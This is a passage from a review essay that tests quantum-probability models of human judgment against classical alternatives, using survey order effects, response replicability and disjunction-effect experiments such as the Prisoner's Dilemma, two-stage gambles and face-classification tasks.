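Weak or absent order effects are not rare. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found no evidence that order affected the answers. A projection model can accommodate this by treating the two questions as compatible. But unless the theory identifies the incompatible pairs beforehand, it could explain away any missing order effect this way. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that questions are incompatible when they are new or unusual, so that people must work out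 an answer on the spot, and that experience with a pair can make it compatible. If so, order effects should shrink with practice, which an experiment could test.

### Classical models that obey the equality

Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical models do not explain the surveys. A Bayesian model that labels answers by question order can fit the results but does not predict them, and a Markov model's probabilities need not satisfy the equality. Busemeyer and Wang add that traditional models of anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from one value and shift it too little, fail on the 70 surveys.

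These arguments show that classical models need not obey the equality, but not that every psychologically reasonable classical model breaks it. In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) describe a class of "repeat-choice" models that yield the equality, either as a parameter-free prediction or as a very likely result. They report that these models account for the data about as well as the quantum model.

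A toy model shows how repeating an answer can produce the QQ equality. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion of Clinton and of Gore, but some people, the copiers, repeat their first answer when asked the second question. A copier's answers always match, while anyone else's match only if their two opinions do. Question order changes neither, so the share of matching answers is the same in both orders, whatever people's opinions are and whoever the copiers are.

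Order still changes the individual rows. Someone who trusts Gore but not Clinton, and who copies, says no twice if Clinton comes first and yes twice if Gore does. Now suppose that 48% of people trust both men, 5% trust only Clinton, 28% trust only Gore and 19% trust neither, and that a third of each group are copiers. These numbers suit the Gallup poll well:

| Pair of answers | Clinton first: model | Clinton first: poll | Gore first: model | Gore first: poll |
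|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton yes, Gore yes | 49.7% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 3.3% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 18.7% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% |
| Clinton no, Gore no | 28.3% | 28.9% | 20.7% | 21.3% |

Every figure the model produces is within 1.3 points of the poll. The model has four adjustable parameters to fit six independent data points, and it needs no superposition or projection. It is deterministic once a person's opinions and habit of copying are fixed. Tull and Ozawa make the more general point that even simple deterministic classical models can produce order effects and satisfy the QQ equality.

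Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because in the toy model order never changes the share of either mixed answer, whereas in the racial-hostility poll both shares changed by ten points or more. A classical account of all the surveys needs further mechanisms, and each could introduce new parameters or break the equality. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) cites an alternative proposal by Costello and Watts that random noise in otherwise classical judgments causes order effects. Their noise model also yields the equality.

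Kellen and colleagues also raise a statistical objection. The 2014 analysis pooled all the respondents in a survey, as if everyone were alike. Pooling does not undermine the QQ equality, but it can make a correct classical model look wrong. Suppose each person's two answers are independent, but half the population says yes to almost anything and the other half says no. The pooled answers will be strongly correlated, and a researcher who tests for independence will reject a model that is true of every individual. Kellen and colleagues found that pooling leads to false rejections of some classical models at rates too high to ignore. The failure of rival classical models in the 2014 analysis is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared.

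In 2014 the equality was a distinctive prediction of the quantum model, because it followed from the theory and no known classical model implied it. Some classical models now imply it too, although their designers already knew the survey results. Having predicted the pattern first still counts in the quantum model's favour, but the surveys no longer clearly support it over the best classical models.

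### The simplest projection models fail

Projection models in which each answer is a single line make a much stricter prediction. As noted earlier, they make a yes equally likely to follow a yes in either order. In a plane, the angle between the two "no" lines is also the same as the angle between the two "yes" lines. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues combine these facts into what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations:

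P(B yes after A yes) = P(A yes after B yes) = P(B no after A no) = P(A no after B no)

The chance of changing from yes to no, or from no to yes, is one minus this number in every case, so this one number fixes all eight conditional probabilities. It is 1/2 in the worked example. The Grand Reciprocity equations imply the QQ equality, but the QQ equality does not imply them.

The Clinton and Gore poll does not come close to satisfying the equations, which require the following four percentages to be equal. After a yes for Clinton, 92% said yes for Gore. After a yes for Gore, 74% said yes for Clinton. After a no for Clinton, 62% said no for Gore, and after a no for Gore, 89% said no for Clinton.

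Boyer-Kassem and colleagues applied the equations to all 72 data sets from the 2014 study. For each data set, they made all six pairwise comparisons of the four probabilities, with a strict correction for multiple tests. At least one comparison failed in 65 data sets, and the median number of failures was four. The seven data sets that passed showed no significant order effect, so a Bayesian model could explain them just as well. Smaller samples tended to have fewer failures, which suggests that some of the seven might fail with more respondents.

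They also tested a quantum model of how people see ambiguous pictures, which Conte and colleagues had proposed in 2009 only in its single-line form. The model failed one of the six comparisons, but this is weak evidence against it because the groups had only 52 and 64 students.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues say that their equations still hold if the angle between the two questions differs from person to person. Their argument gives everyone equal weight in each average, but in a poll, only people who said yes to A count towards the chance of a yes to B after a yes to A. Suppose half the population starts on "A yes" and treats the two questions as identical, while the other half starts on "A no" and has the lines 45 degrees apart. The first half always says yes to both questions. The second half always says no to A, then says no to B half the time. In the pooled data, a yes to A is always followed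 by a yes to B, but a no to A is followed by a no to B only half the time, even though each person obeys the equations. The 65 failures therefore exclude single-line models in which everyone shares the same angle, but not all single-line models.

Wang and Busemeyer had always allowed answers to be represented by planes or larger spaces, and the Grand Reciprocity equations do not apply to those models. But the larger models lose much of the simplicity that made projection in a plane attractive. A survey that asks two questions in both orders yields six independent probabilities, and the QQ equality alone still leaves five free to vary. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a larger model to state all its parameters and look for further constraints that data could violate.

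Adding a third question could provide one such constraint. Wang and Busemeyer note that, in a plane, the similarity between A and B and the similarity between B and C would together predict the similarity between A and C, and so the size and direction of the order effects for that pair. This version of the test is less promising because the plane models failed, but researchers could test a larger model with few parameters in the same way, by fitting it to some pairs of questions and predicting the results for the others.

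### Work from 2026

Recent papers still treat the equality as important evidence. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, from July 2026, states that studies of attitudes, perception and memory have all corroborated it, though this is a summary of earlier studies and not a new test. The paper also emphasises that the quantum model has no free parameter that could be adjusted to fit a violation of the equality, but the copying model has no such parameter either.

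*Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* (Basu, 2026) proposes a more demanding test than looking for order effects. People in virtual reality would see a landmark and a map, in either order, before choosing a route. The study would fit a five-parameter quantum model and a seven-parameter classical model to choices in some environments, then test how well each predicts choices in others.

So far Basu has tried this only on simulated data. When the quantum model had generated the data, the comparison selected it 85% of the time with 240 observations for each environment and order, and 95% of the time with 480. It never selected the quantum model when the classical model had generated the data. The design can therefore distinguish these two models, but with real people the quantum model would also have to outperform classical models in which people tend to repeat or carry over earlier responses.

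Kellen and colleagues also recommend moving away from pooled data, which would mean following the same people through several questions. Unlike a split survey, this would show whether someone who has answered A and then B gives the same answer when asked A again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that people often do, and that projection has trouble explaining both this repetition and order effects together.

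## Whether answering a question changes the state of mind

An order effect in a poll could come from answering the earlier question, or only from the thoughts that question brings up. Experimenters can better isolate the effect of answering by showing everyone the same material and asking only some people for a first judgment on it. In one such experiment, which Tull and Ozawa take from Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook, participants looked at pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. They chose to attack 69% of the time when that was their only decision, and 59% of the time when they first had to classify the face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy".

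A quantum model treats the classification as a projection. If nobody asks for it, the amplitudes for the routes through "good guy" and "bad guy" are added before squaring, as in the earlier worked example, which changes the chance of attacking. The model reproduces both figures only because the modeller sets a free angle to produce the ten-point gap. No value of that angle fits the results for another set of pictures, of wide faces. A three-state classical model can fit either set, so the experiment supports only the claim that giving a judgment changes people.

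Under projection, a question repeated immediately must get the same answer, but the answer may change if an incompatible question comes in between.

### Asking A, then B, then A again

Khrennikov and colleagues think that people would repeat their answers to many opinion questions, even after answering a different question in between. For example, they expect that someone who calls Clinton honest and then gives an opinion of Gore would call Clinton honest again if asked. They call this pattern response replicability, but they don't claim it for every question. Someone who says they want a chocolate bar may answer differently after being asked about losing weight. People must also be able to recognise the question. In a 1962 experiment they discuss, observers judged hundreds of times which of two patches of light was slightly brighter. The observers couldn't tell whether they had judged the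 same display before, and they didn't reliably repeat their responses.

The expectation that people will repeat their answer to an opinion question, known as replicability, rests mostly on common sense. Khrennikov and colleagues knew of no systematic study of it in 2014, and *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) describes it as not yet clearly confirmed. In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025), Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues call the evidence "very scant" even for the same question asked twice in a row.

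If people always repeat their answers, projection models cannot explain order effects, because Khrennikov and colleagues proved that no such model can combine response replicability with an order effect. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the lines for "A yes" and "B yes" are separated by an angle θ, and a person who has just said yes to A is asked B and then A again. They can return to "A yes" through "B yes", with probability cos² θ × cos² θ, or through "B no", with probability sin² θ × sin² θ. The chance of repeating the yes is therefore cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ, which is 1/2 at 45 degrees and 0.79 at 20 degrees. It reaches 1 only at 0 or 90 degrees, where the two questions share a pair of lines and their order makes no difference.

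Tull and Ozawa give a short proof for any number of dimensions. Let P be the projection onto "A yes" and Q the projection onto "B yes". The probability of a yes to A and then a yes to B is ‖QPψ‖². By Pythagoras's theorem, this splits into two parts, according to the answer when A comes round again:

‖QPψ‖² = ‖PQPψ‖² + ‖(1 − P)QPψ‖²

The last term is the probability of answering yes, yes and then no. Response replicability requires it to be zero. If it is zero for every state ψ, then (1 − P)QP = 0, which means that

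QP = PQP

Transposing a product of projections reverses the order of multiplication. Transposing both sides therefore leaves the right side the same and changes the left side to PQ. So PQ = QP, and the order of the questions cannot matter.

The proof uses every possible state, and real participants might occupy only a few special ones. But Khrennikov and colleagues need replicability only for states close to the actual one, and Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that rules out combining order effects with replicability for any single state. Noisier kinds of quantum measurement don't allow the combination either. In *On a possibility to combine the order effect with sequential reproducibility*, Basieva and Khrennikov (2015) searched among instruments that change the state with a single matrix for each answer and found none that allow it.

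However, the theorem is about people who always repeat their answers, and a projection model can accommodate people who usually do. In a plane, someone who has said yes to A and then yes to B will repeat the yes to A with probability cos² θ, the same probability with which they said yes to B after A. In larger spaces the chance of repeating can be higher but never lower. In the Gallup poll, 92% of those who called Clinton honest went on to call Gore honest. If the interviewer had then asked about Clinton again, any projection model would predict that at least 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of those who had called Clinton honest would do so again. We can't tell by common sense whether the true rate is 85%, 95% or 100%, so an experiment would have to ask people A, then B, then A again, and count how many repeat their first answer.

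### An experiment with repeated ratings

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, ran the first direct test. Busemeyer had also co-authored the impossibility proof. They recruited 325 people online in the United States and used 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research. Participants rated issue A on a slider from 0 to 100, then issue B, then A again. They also had to memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two ratings, to make the ratings harder to remember.

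Many ratings changed. The standard deviation of each participant's changes across the 12 issues averaged about 10 points, with a quarter of participants below 3.5 and a quarter above 15. Busemeyer and Wang compared the results with their quantum model from *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*. According to that model, the less closely A and B are related, the less closely the two ratings of A should agree. The 12 pairs followed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two measures. In 10 of the pairs, the second rating of A was also more closely related to the rating of B than the first was.

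These results are weaker support for projection than they look. Few people can place a slider on exactly the same point twice, so some of the change may be imprecision. Imprecision would also contribute to the 0.86 correlation, because erratic ratings of an issue correlate poorly both with ratings of other issues and with repeat ratings of the same issue. Unlike a simple error model, projection predicts that people will give A an identical rating the second time if nothing comes in between, but the experiment had no such condition. Busemeyer and Wang left it out because the interval would have been shorter and the first rating easier to remember. Replacing B with an unrelated question would have solved the timing problem.

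Random imprecision doesn't explain why the second ratings of A moved towards B, but the wording might. The repeated question began by reminding people that they had "just thought about" issue B, and asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT". Busemeyer and colleagues now call the results controversial for this reason. Memory could also have encouraged people to repeat their first ratings. Participants recalled the three-digit numbers almost perfectly, so they may well have remembered their ratings too. Given these possible influences, the experiment cannot show how often people change their answers when simply asked again.

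People can also move a slider without changing their minds. Even when B was as different from A as possible, the quantum model predicted only a 10% chance that the second rating of A would cross the midpoint. A poll that records only yes or no might therefore find very few changed answers whether or not the model is right.

### Adding memory to projection

The obvious reply to the impossibility proof is that people repeat an answer because they remember giving it. Khrennikov and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that if memory and a wish to be consistent can explain repeated answers, ordinary psychology might also explain order effects, and the quantum model would then be unnecessary. They add that some classical theories have the same difficulty with repetition, which is why experimenters often put filler questions between repeats.

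Busemeyer and colleagues describe two models that add memory. In the 2023 model, some people judge a repeated question afresh by projection and may change their answer, while others repeat their first answer. The 2025 model gives everyone a memory that records each question as answered yes, answered no or not yet asked, and people consult their beliefs only for questions not yet asked. Since first answers still come from projection, both models still predict order effects and the QQ equality.

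The memory in the 2025 model is entirely classical and has the same nine states as Tull and Ozawa's classical model, in which people repeat their answers. Adding this memory removes one of the few tests of projection, because the model now predicts that people will repeat an answer regardless of how giving it affected their beliefs.

### Replacing projection with other instruments

*Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) keeps the quantum formalism but drops projection. Its instruments produce both order effects and response replicability. Each answer sets the person's opinion on the other question to its opposite, so a yes to A is always followed by a no to B, and then by another yes to A. This shows that the two effects can occur together, but no poll has this pattern of answers. In the Clinton and Gore poll, more than three quarters of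 people gave matching answers.

A more realistic model followed in *Modeling combination of question order effect, response replicability effect, and QQ-equality* (2020). As Busemeyer and colleagues explain it, everyone can start with a definite opinion on both questions and report it truthfully. People differ in what answering does to their other opinion:

| Type of person | Effect of an answer on the other opinion | The two answers |
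|---|---|---|
| Unmoved | None | Match if the two opinions did |
| Contrasting | Becomes the opposite of the answer | Never match |
| Copying | Becomes the same as the answer | Always match |

The copiers here behave like those in the earlier toy model, so one who trusts Clinton but not Gore answers differently depending on which question comes first. But she also comes to believe what she says, and she repeats her first answer when the interviewer returns to that question. As in the toy model, the QQ equality holds because order never affects whether a person's two answers match.

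Contrasting people explain the shifts in mixed answers that copying alone could not, such as those in the racial-hostility poll. A contrasting person who starts with a yes to both questions will answer "A yes, B no" if A comes first and "A no, B yes" if B comes first. With the right numbers of contrasting and copying people, the model can reproduce the results of any two-question survey that satisfies the QQ equality.

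The Clinton and Gore poll results very nearly satisfy the equality, so the model fits them closely. But Tull and Ozawa, one of whom helped devise the model, show that it can be rewritten as a deterministic classical model. It has 12 states, one for each combination of two possible opinions on each of the two questions and three types of person. Each answer either leaves a person in the same state or moves them to another by a fixed rule, so the probabilities come only from the proportion of people who start in each state. The original version allows superpositions, but Busemeyer and colleagues note that it then reduces to a model without them.

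A classical model of this kind can produce the QQ equality without any quantum assumption if people answer consistently. Suppose that everyone has an opinion on A and on B, reports it when asked, and follows one fixed rule about whether answering one question reverses their opinion on the other. If answering A reversed a person's opinion on B but answering B did not change their opinion on A, they would give two different answers to B when asked B, then A, then B again. So for people who never contradict themselves, either both questions reverse the other opinion or neither does. In both cases, a person's answers match in one order exactly when they match in the other, so the QQ equality holds.

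The three-type model considerably weakens the case for the projection assumption. It accounts for order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality, even though in it people have settled opinions before they answer, the questions are compatible, and no answer projects the state. The evidence therefore supports only the more modest claim that answering can change what people think. Ozawa and Khrennikov accept much of this, and concluded in 2019 that order effects come from the way answers change the state, not from incompatibility between the questions.

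*Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* also recommends a class of repeatable measurements that are not projections, while noting that quantum physicists hardly ever use them. These measurements can satisfy the QQ equality or violate it. This may be useful, since the paper cites recent data on aesthetic judgments that violate the equality, but the theory then no longer predicts the equality, which is what made projection worth testing. The Brussels group loosens the theory further by changing the rule for probabilities. The model in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) allows full or partial replicability. It exactly fits both the Clinton and Gore poll, which obeys the equality, and the Rose and Jackson poll, which violates it, so it excludes very little.

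The memory models still use projection, but an experiment might distinguish them from the three-type model. In the 2025 memory model, a person can remember agreeing with A and repeat that answer, even though answering B has since made them doubt it. In the three-type model, the repeated answer is always the person's current opinion. A researcher could look for the hidden doubt by asking A, then B, and then a new question closely related to A, for which people have no earlier answer to repeat.

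## Choices that depart from the law of total probability

Quantum models also predict that when someone has not settled whether an event happened, the two possibilities can interfere. The person can then be less likely, or more likely, to make a given choice than if they had settled the question either way. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in games, gambles and decisions about faces.

### Deriving the interference term

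The earlier worked example had an interference term of −1/2, and the general formula takes only a few lines. Any state ψ is the sum of its projections onto "A yes" and "A no", so projecting it onto "B yes" gives

P<sub>B</sub>ψ = P<sub>B</sub>P<sub>A</sub>ψ + P<sub>B</sub>(1 − P<sub>A</sub>)ψ

Call the two arrows on the right u and v. The squared length of u is P(A then B), and the squared length of v is P(not A then B). If nobody asks A, the probability of a yes to B is the squared length of the two arrows added together:

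‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between u and v. The last part is the interference term:

Δ = 2√(P(A then B) × P(not A then B)) × cos φ

In the worked example, the two arrows point in opposite directions, so cos φ is −1. When the coordinates are complex numbers, φ also includes a phase difference and can take any value, even if a single line represents "B yes".

The same term appears in quantum models of how a choice affects later confidence, and of why people depart from the bets they planned.

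### A game against an unknown opponent

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the sure-thing principle in 1954. Under this principle, if a person would take an action knowing that an event had happened, and would also take it knowing that it had not, they should take it without knowing whether it happened. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir named violations of this principle the disjunction effect in 1992.

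One of their tests used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the opponent does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026), participants played a series of single games and believed that they faced a different student each time. In some games, the experimenters revealed the opponent's move first. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know the opponent's move.

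If the uninformed condition were a mixture of the two informed ones, its defection rate would lie between 84% and 97%. A quantum model puts the uninformed player in a superposition of expecting defection and expecting cooperation, and treats learning the opponent's move as a projection onto one of the two. If both expectations are equally likely, the law of total probability gives 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.905. To match the observed rate of 0.63, the interference term Δ has to be −0.275, which makes cos φ about −0.30.

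However, the simplest quantum model, which has two dimensions, cannot produce these rates. In two dimensions, the Grand Reciprocity equations require the two informed rates to add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.81. A quantum model of this game therefore needs more than two dimensions.

### The two-stage gamble

In Tversky and Shafir's other test, participants imagined that they had just taken a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to take it again. Most took it after a win and most took it after a loss, but most declined when they didn't know the result. Tversky and Shafir suggested that winners feel they are playing with the house's money and losers want to make up their loss, while people who don't know the result have two conflicting reasons to play and lose sight of both.

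Later attempts to find the effect had mixed results. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner ran four versions in 2001, one of them with real money, and found no significant effect in any. Lambdin and Burdsal replied in 2007 that the right test looks only at people who gamble after both known outcomes, and ran an experiment of their own. The largest of these studies came in 2020 from Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, who also tabulate the earlier results. These are the percentages who took the second bet in experiments where everyone faced all three conditions:

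| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| 2001 | 35 | 80% | 38% | 43% |
| 2007 | 55 | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| 2020, mixed order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| 2020, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| 2020, unknown result first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% |

The 2020 figures are for the original stakes of $200 and $100. The rate for an unknown result is below both other rates only in the 1992 and 2007 rows. In the last row, it is above both.

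The last two rows come from the same online experiment. Of the 1,119 people who completed it, Broekaert and colleagues analysed data from the 822 who passed their attention checks. Participants considered imaginary bets at five stakes, from winning $50 or losing $25 up to winning $400 or losing $200. Roughly half saw all the bets with a known result first, and the rest saw those with an unknown result first.

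When the cases with an unknown result came first, people took the second bet significantly more often than after a win or a loss. Broekaert and colleagues call this an inflation effect. Tversky and Shafir had seen something similar when 87 people read all three versions on one page, with the unknown result last. They proposed that people noticed they would accept the second bet whether they had won or lost. This can't explain the inflation in 2020, because it appeared among people who had not yet seen the other cases.

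The original disjunction effect barely appeared. Broekaert and colleagues separated the 429 people who sometimes refused a bet offered on its own from the 393 who never did. The more cautious group showed a small disjunction effect when the known results came first (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after correcting for tied scores). The inflation effect was also concentrated in this group. The less cautious group showed neither effect reliably.

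Participants in 2020 also gambled more after a loss than after a win, the reverse of the earlier experiments. They were online workers paid 90 cents for the task, so they may have approached the bets differently from Tversky and Shafir's participants. Order and attitude to risk strongly affect the result, and a theory of the disjunction effect has to explain why the effect sometimes reverses.

### Fitting the gambles

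Broekaert and colleagues fitted three models to these choices: a quantum model, a Markov model built to resemble it as closely as possible, and a simpler statistical model that turned the appeal of each bet into a probability. Across the two groups, the measure of misfit was 42 for the quantum model and about 123 for each of the others. Each model had nine parameters, so the quantum model's better fit was not due to having more of them.

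The comparison favours the quantum model in another way. The Markov model starts someone who doesn't know the result at a weighted average of the starting points for a win and a loss. Its prediction for an unknown result therefore lies between its predictions for the known ones, whatever the parameter values, so it could not have fitted the inflation effect. The comparison counts against that classical model, but a model in which not knowing the result is itself a reason to gamble or decline could have done better, and none of the three models included this.

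The study is also evidence against the explanation Tversky and Shafir offered. They used prospect theory, a model in which people weigh gains and losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. If people who don't know the first result treat it as zero, the theory predicts they will be less willing to play again. But it also predicts that people will gamble more as the stakes rise, whereas people in the 2020 study gambled less.

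### Classifying a face before deciding

The face experiments mentioned earlier test for interference when people settle a question for themselves. Townsend and colleagues introduced the task in 2000. Narrow faces were "bad guys" on 60% of trials, and wide faces were "good guys" on 60%. Attacking a bad guy brought a reward 70% of the time, as did withdrawing from a good guy. After training, participants classified a face before acting on some trials and only acted on others. The choices of a quarter of the 138 participants violated the law of total probability to a statistically significant degree, whereas chance alone would produce such violations in about one in twenty.

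In a 2009 version with 26 participants, people attacked narrow faces on 69% of trials when they didn't classify the face first and on 59% when they did. On the trials with a classification, they called the face a good guy 17% of the time and a bad guy 83% of the time. They said "good guy" and attacked on 7% of these trials, and said "bad guy" and attacked on 52%, which add up to 59%. After saying "bad guy" they attacked 0.52/0.83 = 63% of the time, which is less often than when they hadn't classified the face.

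For a quantum model, Δ is 0.69 − 0.59 = 0.10, and the formula gives

cos φ = 0.10 / (2√(0.07 × 0.52)) ≈ 0.26

The angle φ is therefore about 1.31 radians, or 75 degrees. If the rate when people only acted had been any other value from 21% to 97%, a different φ would have fitted it.

A two-dimensional model can be tested because it requires the attack rates after the two classifications to add up to 1. The same prediction failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For narrow faces, the sum is 0.07/0.17 + 0.52/0.83, or about 1.04, which is close enough to 1 for such a small experiment.

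Wide faces are the problem. Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, report both the 2009 results and a larger experiment of their own, averaging each participant's rates instead of pooling all the trials:

| Faces | People | Attack after "good guy" | Attack after "bad guy" | Attack overall, after classifying | Attack without classifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
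| Narrow, 2009 | 26 | 43% | 64% | 60% | 69% |
| Wide, 2009 | 26 | 36% | 53% | 38% | 39% |
| Narrow, 2016 | 126 | 41% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| Wide, 2016 | 138 | 39% | 52% | 41% | 42% |

The one-point gap for wide faces is easy to fit, since it only needs a cosine near zero. But in a plane, the attack rates after the two classifications are cos² θ and sin² θ, where θ is the angle between the lines for the categories and the lines for the actions, so they must add up to 1. They add up to 0.89 in 2009 and 0.91 in 2016, so no value of θ can produce both rates in either year. Differences between people are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because if each participant's two rates added up to 1, the averages would too, apart from the effect of people who never used one of the categories.

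The simplest quantum model, which represents "bad guy" with a single line, also wrongly predicts that the shape of the face no longer affects whether people attack once they have given that answer. In both experiments, participants who had said "bad guy" attacked narrow faces more often than wide ones. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the simplest Markov model for the task makes the same wrong prediction. Their larger quantum model allows a gap of six points for narrow faces and none for wide ones, close to the observed gaps of four points and one point in the 2016 experiment. However, it predicts a 62% attack rate for wide faces that participants had called bad guys, which is ten points too high.

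The effect for narrow faces fell from nine points to four, which also suggests that the small 2009 sample exaggerated it. The remaining effect is hard to explain with classical models that use the same parameters on both kinds of trial, and Wang and Busemeyer prove that no such Markov model can produce interference. But saying "bad guy" aloud could make people more cautious about attacking, and classical models in which responding changes a person's state allow for that.

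### Being told an outcome is not the same as the outcome

In the games and gambles, the experimenters told participants the missing fact. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) argue in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* that psychologists have misread these results by confusing an event with being told about it.

In their main example, half the people in a population would bet again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. The betting rate is therefore 50% after news of a win, 50% after news of a loss and zero without news. This is an extreme disjunction effect at the group level, but every individual obeys the sure-thing principle, because nobody would bet again both after a win and after a loss.

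The law of total probability also holds because, as Dzhafarov and Kon argued for order effects, choices made in different conditions are different variables. Without news, the chance of betting is zero among winners, among losers and on average, while with news all three figures are 50%.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens then work out what group rates can show about the sure-thing principle. Suppose 90% would bet after news of a win and 80% after news of a loss. At most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% would bet in both. If everyone obeys the principle, those people must also bet without news. In general, the rate without news must be at least the sum of the two rates with news minus 100%, and by the same reasoning about refusals, it can be at most their sum.

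Tversky and Shafir also ran the gamble with separate groups and found rates of 69%, 57% and 38%. The minimum is 69 + 57 − 100 = 26%, which is below 38%, so those data are consistent with everyone obeying the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call for re-examining other studies that rely on comparing group rates, including the 2020 experiment and one by Ziano and colleagues from 2021.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum share of players who would defect whichever move they heard is 97 + 84 − 100 = 81%, far above the 63% who defected without news. Unless sampling error is very large, some players would have defected on hearing either move but cooperated on hearing nothing. This violates the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice, but not classical probability. In another of Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's examples, everyone violates the principle and all three rates are 50%.

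Comparing the same person's choices across conditions can provide more direct evidence. In the 1992 gamble, 26 of the 98 participants bet after both known results but not when the result was unknown, and another four did the reverse. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens count all 30 as violations. Broekaert and colleagues object that each choice is partly random, like a toss of a biased coin, so three choices don't reveal a settled preference.

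The 1992 data fit this objection closely. If each choice were random and independent, at the group's rates, a participant would bet after a win, bet after a loss and decline when the result was unknown with probability 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 = 0.26, and 27% did so. The other seven patterns also match to within about a percentage point. So the 30 participants need not be a special group with inconsistent preferences. The low rate of betting when the result was unknown still needs an explanation, but the individual patterns add little evidence beyond that rate. In the large 2020 experiment, only 6% to 8% of people showed the pattern at the original stakes.

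Gelastopoulos and Le Mens exclude experiments that ask people to guess the missing fact, because guessing gives them no new information. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to the face task when people classify the face themselves.

### Letting expectations come in degrees

Quantum modellers could reply that they meant the player's expectation of the opponent's move, not the actual move. Nasu and Maruyama take up this reading and find that the usual classical calculation makes a strong assumption. It works out the rate for uninformed players from the two rates for informed players, and so treats every uninformed player as certain which move the opponent will make.

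Their own model gives each player a degree of expectation between 0 and 1 that the opponent will defect. Players close to 1 behave like those who know that the opponent defected, and players close to 0 behave like those who know that the opponent cooperated. Players in the middle can behave in their own way. Suppose that 10% of players are near each extreme and 80% are in between. To reproduce the overall rate of 63%, those in the middle must defect at a rate q that satisfies

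0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.8 × q = 0.63

which gives q = 0.56. The law of total probability holds exactly, with three groups of players instead of two.

Nasu and Maruyama prove that this works for any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. If the groups at the extremes are small enough, some possible value of q always gives the right total. The three-group model can therefore match every set of such rates that a quantum model can produce, so fitting the three rates from the Prisoner's Dilemma is no reason to prefer the quantum model. Other classical models can fit them too. Nasu and Maruyama cite a more elaborate Markov model by Xin and colleagues, and classical networks by Moreira and Wichert that need increasingly complex hidden variables.

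The theorem also shows that the three-group model explains little. The model would have fitted an uninformed rate of 99% as easily as one of 63%, and it doesn't explain why undecided players should cooperate more than players who are sure either way. Experiments have not measured how players with intermediate expectations behave, so q can be set to whatever value fits the data.

In the classical account, an uncertain player has a definite degree of expectation that the opponent will defect, whether or not anyone asks about it, while in the quantum account the player has no settled answer until asked. Asking uninformed players how likely they think defection is could supply the missing rate, but a quantum modeller would expect the question to change what they do next. Comparing their choices with those of players who weren't asked would show whether it does.

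### Predicting the effect from payoffs

The quantum modellers' best reply is that their model does more than fit three numbers. Pothos and Busemeyer say that their 2009 model of the Prisoner's Dilemma predicts both the sign and the size of Δ from psychological assumptions. The model uses the game's payoffs, which favour defection, and cognitive dissonance, the principle from social psychology that people bring their beliefs and actions into line. A player inclined to cooperate therefore comes to expect the opponent to cooperate too. This expectation can shift along with the action only if the player hasn't been told the opponent's move, because being told fixes it.

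This would be an advantage over a model that leaves q free. But a Markov model can also include dissonance, which is not a quantum idea. The quantum model can predict rates outside the range of the informed rates because of interference, whereas a matched Markov model can only average them.

It is less clear how far the model predicted these results in advance. Shafir and Tversky had published their rates 17 years before the model, so its designers knew what it had to produce. The 2009 face experiment is a better example of advance prediction, since Wang and Busemeyer report that the model led them to predict interference before they had the data. But Townsend and colleagues had already found violations of the law of total probability in that task, and the simple version of the quantum model predicts only that interference can occur, without explaining why it appears for narrow faces but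 not wide ones.

The gambling results are even harder to reconcile with the claim about sign. The 2020 experiment used the same payoffs in both orders, yet the cautious group gambled more on an unknown result in one order and slightly less in the other. The quantum model accommodates this change with parameters for what people carry over from earlier bets, but Broekaert and colleagues estimated those parameters from the same choices. They also fitted the model to all five stakes together. Fitting it to three and predicting choices at the other two would have tested more strictly whether the payoffs determine the effect.

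## The conjunction fallacy and other errors of probability judgment

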